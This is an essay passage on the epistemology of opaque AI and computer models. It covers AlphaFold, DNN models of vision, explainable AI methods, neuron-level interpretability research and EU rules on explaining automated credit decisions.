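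Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, presents the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true: AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, predictions count as scientific knowledge only if somebody can derive them from established principles, and scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. She rejects the third. Researchers use most of the predictions without testing them first, for instance in drug discovery, where experiments come much later. She argues that the predictions count as knowledge because they are trustworthy and have a working role in collective research, even if no individual understands their source. Song (2026) also attributes AlphaFold's reliability to its place in scientific practice, and denies that correspondence to external objects is enough.

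But AlphaFold's output does offer correspondence. It gives positions in space for the atoms of a protein, which a biologist can read much as a student reads a ball-and-stick model. Although the network is opaque, the structure it produces is a fairly transparent model of a molecule. For someone who wants to know where a drug might bind, the positions are the relevant elements, and the remaining question is whether they are correct.

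Protein structure predictors are less useful to somebody who wants to know how proteins fold than to somebody who only wants their final shape. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022) compared the intermediate steps of several predictors, including AlphaFold 2, with experimental data on folding. The steps contained some information about the folding pathway, but less than simple features such as the length of the chain. A network can therefore predict the final shape correctly without representing how the protein reaches it.

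Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) are more hopeful. Philosophers have long argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, Rowbottom and colleagues think a similar argument applies to AlphaFold 2, whose success may show that it represents important aspects of its target. Some researchers now look for such representations inside the networks. *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (2026) studies AlphaFold 2's 93 million learned parameters as a scientific object in their own right, altering them systematically to find out what they encode. *PairSAE* (2026) links internal representations in Boltz-2, a related system, to structural concepts that biologists can interpret.

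This work counts against Greif's suggestion that scientists cannot recruit DNNs for explanation. It also supports his view that somebody has to establish the correspondence, since accurate predictions did not reveal it. But they can start doing so after training, for a purpose the network's makers may not have had.

### Neural networks as models of vision

Some neuroscientists use DNNs as models of the ventral visual stream, the series of brain areas that helps people and other primates recognise objects. The networks can predict how visual neurons will respond to new images, often better than older models do. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues think their title's question is badly posed. Researchers first have to say what they want to explain and which features of the network they attribute to the brain. A researcher might claim that the brain processes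 images in a similar series of stages, without claiming that it learns by backpropagation.

Such claims, like those of PP, can prove false. If a network's layers correspond to brain areas in the same order, activity from an early visual area should fit an early layer. Colaço and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sexton and Love replaced activity in a network with brain activity and measured how well the network could still categorise images. Even activity from early areas worked only in a late layer. Other critics object that the networks rely on texture where people rely on shape.

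Colaço and colleagues also distinguish the intelligibility of a model from the intelligibility of its mapping to the target. Researchers usually connect a network to the brain by linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of the units' activity that best predicts how fast a neuron fires. The regression can predict well even if nobody knows why those weights work, so somebody could understand every layer of the network and still not know what it has in common with the brain.

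Greif conceded in 2022 that researchers could adapt DNNs to make partial models of human vision. So indifference to explanation cannot be an essential property of DNNs, although some of his wording suggests it is. It reflects why people usually build them. Beisbart similarly says that DNNs are, as such, models of their targets only if the target is itself a network or a human learner, and not if it is something like the weather, which nobody supposes has a network's layers.

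### Purpose and universality

Greif concludes that transparency depends primarily on the purposes of modelling and not on computational properties. Taken literally, this conflicts with his claim that the opacity of computer models stems from universality, which is surely a computational property.

Universality and purpose are best read as explaining different things. Universality makes computer models opaque by default, and purpose determines whether anyone builds the missing correspondence between model and target. PP models and DNNs are both opaque by default but differ in purpose. On this reading, Greif's thesis is about what varies between computer models, and it is consistent with his account of what they share.

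The purpose need not be the original designer's. A biologist who reads a protein structure and a researcher who studies the network that produced it have different aims, so different elements are relevant to them. Having a purpose also does not guarantee success. PP researchers intended their error signals to match something in the brain, but the recordings from mice and monkeys suggest that some do not.

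Computational properties also affect how hard it is to establish the correspondence. Whatever the purpose, it is easier to find out what two variables represent than what 93 million parameters do. Ratti adds that these properties can also change the purpose. In cancer genomics, the opacity of the best models leads biologists to pursue prediction and classification, although the goal of their discipline has been mechanistic explanation. This partly reverses the order of explanation in Greif's account, where purpose explains opacity.

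## What explainable AI can show, and to whom

Explainable AI (XAI) is a set of methods for making a finished model easier to understand without rebuilding it. A bank that scores loan applicants with a neural network might fit a short list of rules that reproduces most of the scores, or calculate how much each item in an applicant's file raised or lowered the score. Greif doubts that such methods address the main problem, for two reasons.

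XAI researchers attribute opacity to complexity, whereas Greif thinks universality is the deeper cause. According to Greif, they hope that people who can follow a model's operations will then also see what it represents. The tank program is a counterexample, because its one line is easy to follow but applies equally well to a drug and to water.

Greif also argues that seeing a model's inner workings more clearly doesn't determine what people can learn from it about the world. He says it may help if it also makes the relation between model and phenomenon easier to grasp. It may also make no difference, since no amount of insight into the program will produce a general formula for the double pendulum.

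The argument from universality is the weaker of the two. The bank's staff chose the network's inputs and output, so only the units in between lack a known meaning, and for many purposes nobody needs to know it. The argument about a model's insides doesn't depend on universality, because it would hold even for a machine that could only score loans.

### Size as a source of opacity

Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist, looks for the source of opacity in the network itself. He calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't tell why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque if they can't tell how its parameters resulted from the training data.

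Søgaard starts with a small model that everybody finds easy to follow, such as a decision tree with a few if-then questions, then adds one suspect property to see whether the model becomes opaque. Size makes a model inference-opaque, since nobody can keep track of a million nested conditions. Training on small random batches of data makes even a network with two parameters training-opaque, as long as the result depends on the order of the batches. He also tests continuous values, nonlinear functions and parameters without a defined meaning, and finds that none of these is enough to make a model opaque.

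Greif's concern is with parameters that have no defined meaning. Søgaard argues that a tree stays clear if one of its nodes stands for a combination of inputs, as mass combines volume and density. That is true, but the reader of such a tree already knows what volume and density are. Søgaard's definition of inference-opacity covers only the path from input to output, and he expressly leaves aside how a network models its data. The tank program is perfectly transparent by his definition, yet what its target is remains open.

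So Søgaard and Greif mostly answer different questions. Søgaard's answer is more useful to somebody who wants to know why a network gave a particular score, and it also explains why XAI is difficult. Søgaard compares an explanation of a large network to a summary of a long book, which becomes less faithful as it gets shorter. Engineers can often remove 19 of every 20 parameters with little loss of performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000.

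### What a network can show about school grades

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, show how scientists can learn about the world from a network whose insides they don't understand. They begin with a linear regression, which has elementwise representation. Laura, a fictional researcher, wants to know how pupils' language skills relate to their maths skills. She uses real data from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20, and fits a straight line:

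predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

The average Portuguese grade is 12.55, and Laura expects a pupil with that grade to get 10.46 in maths. Each extra point in Portuguese goes with another 0.77 points in maths, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91.

Laura then trains a three-layer network on all the attributes, including age and parents' education. The mean squared error falls from 16.0 to 8.9, so a typical error shrinks from 4 grade points to about 3. Part of this improvement probably comes from the extra information, since the straight line used only the Portuguese grade. But the network's weights mean nothing by themselves, because a large weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or make no difference, depending on all the other weights.

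Freiesleben and colleagues therefore treat the network as representing something only as a whole, and they use statistical theory to work out what. If training penalises squared errors, the best possible predictor gives, for each combination of attributes, the average maths grade of pupils with that combination. This average is a fact about pupils, and a good network comes close to it. A "property descriptor" is a calculation that turns the network's predictions into an answer to a question about the pupils. Laura wants to know what maths grade to expect at a given Portuguese grade p, and the descriptor is

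expected maths grade at p = average of the network's predictions for pupils with Portuguese grade p

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three pupils have a 12 in Portuguese and the network predicts maths grades of 9, 10 and 14 for them. The answer for p = 12 is then their average, 11. This average reflects the pupils' other attributes in the proportions found among pupils with that grade. Laura repeats this for every Portuguese grade and gets a curve, which shows something a straight line could not show, that maths grades depend strongly on Portuguese grades between about 8 and 17 but apparently not outside that range. She can't be sure about the two ends, because few pupils have such grades and the margins of error there are wide.

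The method has its conditions:

- The pupils in the data must be independent draws from the population that Laura wants to know about, and the network must predict well.
- Laura must give the network realistic cases. Many XAI methods shuffle attributes at random and so produce pupils who could hardly exist.
- If her margins of error are to cover the network's own mistakes, she has to assume that training yields the best predictor on average. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that nobody can test this.
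- The answers are only about associations. The curve doesn't show whether extra lessons in Portuguese would improve anyone's maths.

For this question, Laura could have averaged the pupils' actual maths grades instead of using the network. Freiesleben and colleagues think the method is more useful when outcomes are hard to measure or lie in the future, because the network can then fill gaps in the data. They also concede that the method is hard to apply to images, because scientists don't ask questions about single pixels.

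Greif's argument about a model's insides holds if taken literally. Laura never looked inside the network, and she would have learned nothing about pupils from its weights if she had. She connected the network to the world through her data, her question and a theorem, all from outside the model. But Greif goes too far in saying that XAI concerns only a model's internal properties. A property descriptor is an XAI method, and its result is about pupils. Freiesleben and colleagues make a more useful distinction between auditing a model, where people look for its faults, and learning about a phenomenon, where they have to trust the model. They think scientists should audit a model several times before learning from it.

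This defence covers only some XAI methods. Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that some popular methods for attributing a prediction to its inputs can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves. Oh still thinks approximate explanations are legitimate in science if researchers use them to form hypotheses and then test these.

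### Neurons that track concepts

Freiesleben and colleagues also considered trying to find a meaning for each element of a network, but they called the analysis of single elements "a hopeless enterprise". One of their examples was a unit in an image network that responded to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. By late 2026 their verdict looked too strong.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had long shared the pessimism about single units, or neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, he argued that researchers had misread the evidence for it. One famous neuron responded to both cats and cars, and he now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a "pole".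 He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what one counts as a single job. For instance, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Other studies support this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that researchers can describe a model's computations as sparsely using neurons as using the features they extract with a second network. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested written descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a given passage rather than in random text. Tigges and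 colleagues, who include Cammarata, don't claim that every neuron has a single meaning.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these are generally related to that fact.

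Understanding most of a model's neurons one at a time still falls far short of understanding the model. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models. Within each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. For each word or word fragment, the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. *Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks it is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings.

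Even if Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, one of Shone and Dunlap's examples suggests that Greif would not have the correspondence he asks for. A neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" both when the text is about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has a clear job that anyone can understand, but the program and the evangelist share only a name, so the neuron corresponds to a fact about words.

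Black's definition also requires relations to match, and a list of what each neuron detects leaves relations out. For example, one neuron might track smoke and another fire, with a strong connection from the first to the second. Fire causes smoke, but the connection may exist only because texts that mention smoke often go on to mention fire. To show that the connection matches something in the world, a researcher would have to say which relation it should match and then test whether it does. With a language model, it isn't obvious whether the target is the world or what people write about it.

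The neuron findings are therefore more useful for auditing than for science. That may be enough for the researchers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain fully how models work, component by component. The team now prioritizes nearer-term safety work, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

### Different people, different explanations

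Greif's argument is about scientists who want to learn from a model, but most people who demand explanations of AI want something else. In *The Meanings of Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Greif separates technical requirements, ethical and political demands, and epistemic norms of transparency. He holds that one has to spell out the epistemic norms before one can respond to the other two. He doesn't go on to develop a theory of who owes an explanation to whom.

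Others have sorted the demands by people's roles. Greif mentions Carlos Zednik, and Markus Langer and colleagues, who treat opacity as depending on the stakeholder and on what that stakeholder knows and intends. He adds that Richard Tomsett and colleagues see this dependence as the main reason AI practitioners can't agree on what opacity means. A refused loan, which is not Greif's example, shows how much the demands can differ.

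The developer of the scoring network wants to know why it fails on certain files, and may have to examine individual neurons to find out. The bank wants to know whether the score predicts default among its own customers and when its staff should overrule it. It can learn much of this by comparing old scores with what borrowers later did, without examining the inside of the network. A regulator may want to know whether the network treats some groups worse than others, and may test it with invented applicants who differ in only one respect. These applicants are acceptable in an audit even if they are quite unrealistic, though they would be a flaw in a study of borrowers.

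The applicant wants to know whether the bank had the right data, what counted against her and whether she can do anything about it. The developer's account of the neurons would be useless to her, however accurate. It might help her to hear that she would have got the loan with 200 euros more income a month, but this describes only the score. It doesn't show that people like her become more likely to repay when they earn 200 euros more.

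A human loan officer might not do better. Søgaard imagines a doctor whose earlier patients with sleep apnoea all happened to have bushy eyebrows, and who now diagnoses it in a man with bushy eyebrows without noticing her bias. We can at least print out every step of a network's calculation. The comparison is a fair warning against holding machines to a standard that people don't meet, although a loan officer, unlike a printout, can answer follow-up questions.

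The harm a mistake could cause matters as well as the person's role. In later work, Sullivan ties the standard for trusting a model to inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false conclusion. When more is at stake, researchers need stronger outside evidence for a model and more transparency about how it reaches its results. Greif's emphasis on purpose misses this, because two researchers with the same interests can face different stakes. In the loan case, different mistakes also harm different people. The bank loses money on a bad loan, while the applicant suffers from a wrong refusal, and the bank has less reason to look for wrong refusals.

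### Explanation in EU law

Greif doesn't discuss EU law, so the comparison here goes beyond his argument. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. EU data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company can't satisfy this duty by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step. It has to explain intelligibly which of her data it used and how. The Court thought it could be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must submit the information to the court or authority, which weighs the interests on both sides.

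This matches Greif's view that an algorithm is not yet an explanation. The Court reached that view by asking what a person needs to understand and contest a decision, and inferring from this which elements were relevant. It did not settle the epistemic norms first, so in this case the legal demand helped determine the epistemic one. This reverses the order Greif proposes, but it fits his broader view that relevance depends on purpose.

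Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation that uses it, such as a bank, to interpret the output and use it properly. Under Article 86, anyone significantly affected by a decision based on such a system can ask that organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act lists scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, but it did not propose to delay Article 86.

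A bank could meet its duties to the applicant under these rules without telling her how well the score predicts repayment. She could hardly check this from her own file, because the evidence is in the records of many borrowers, which the bank has and a regulator can demand.
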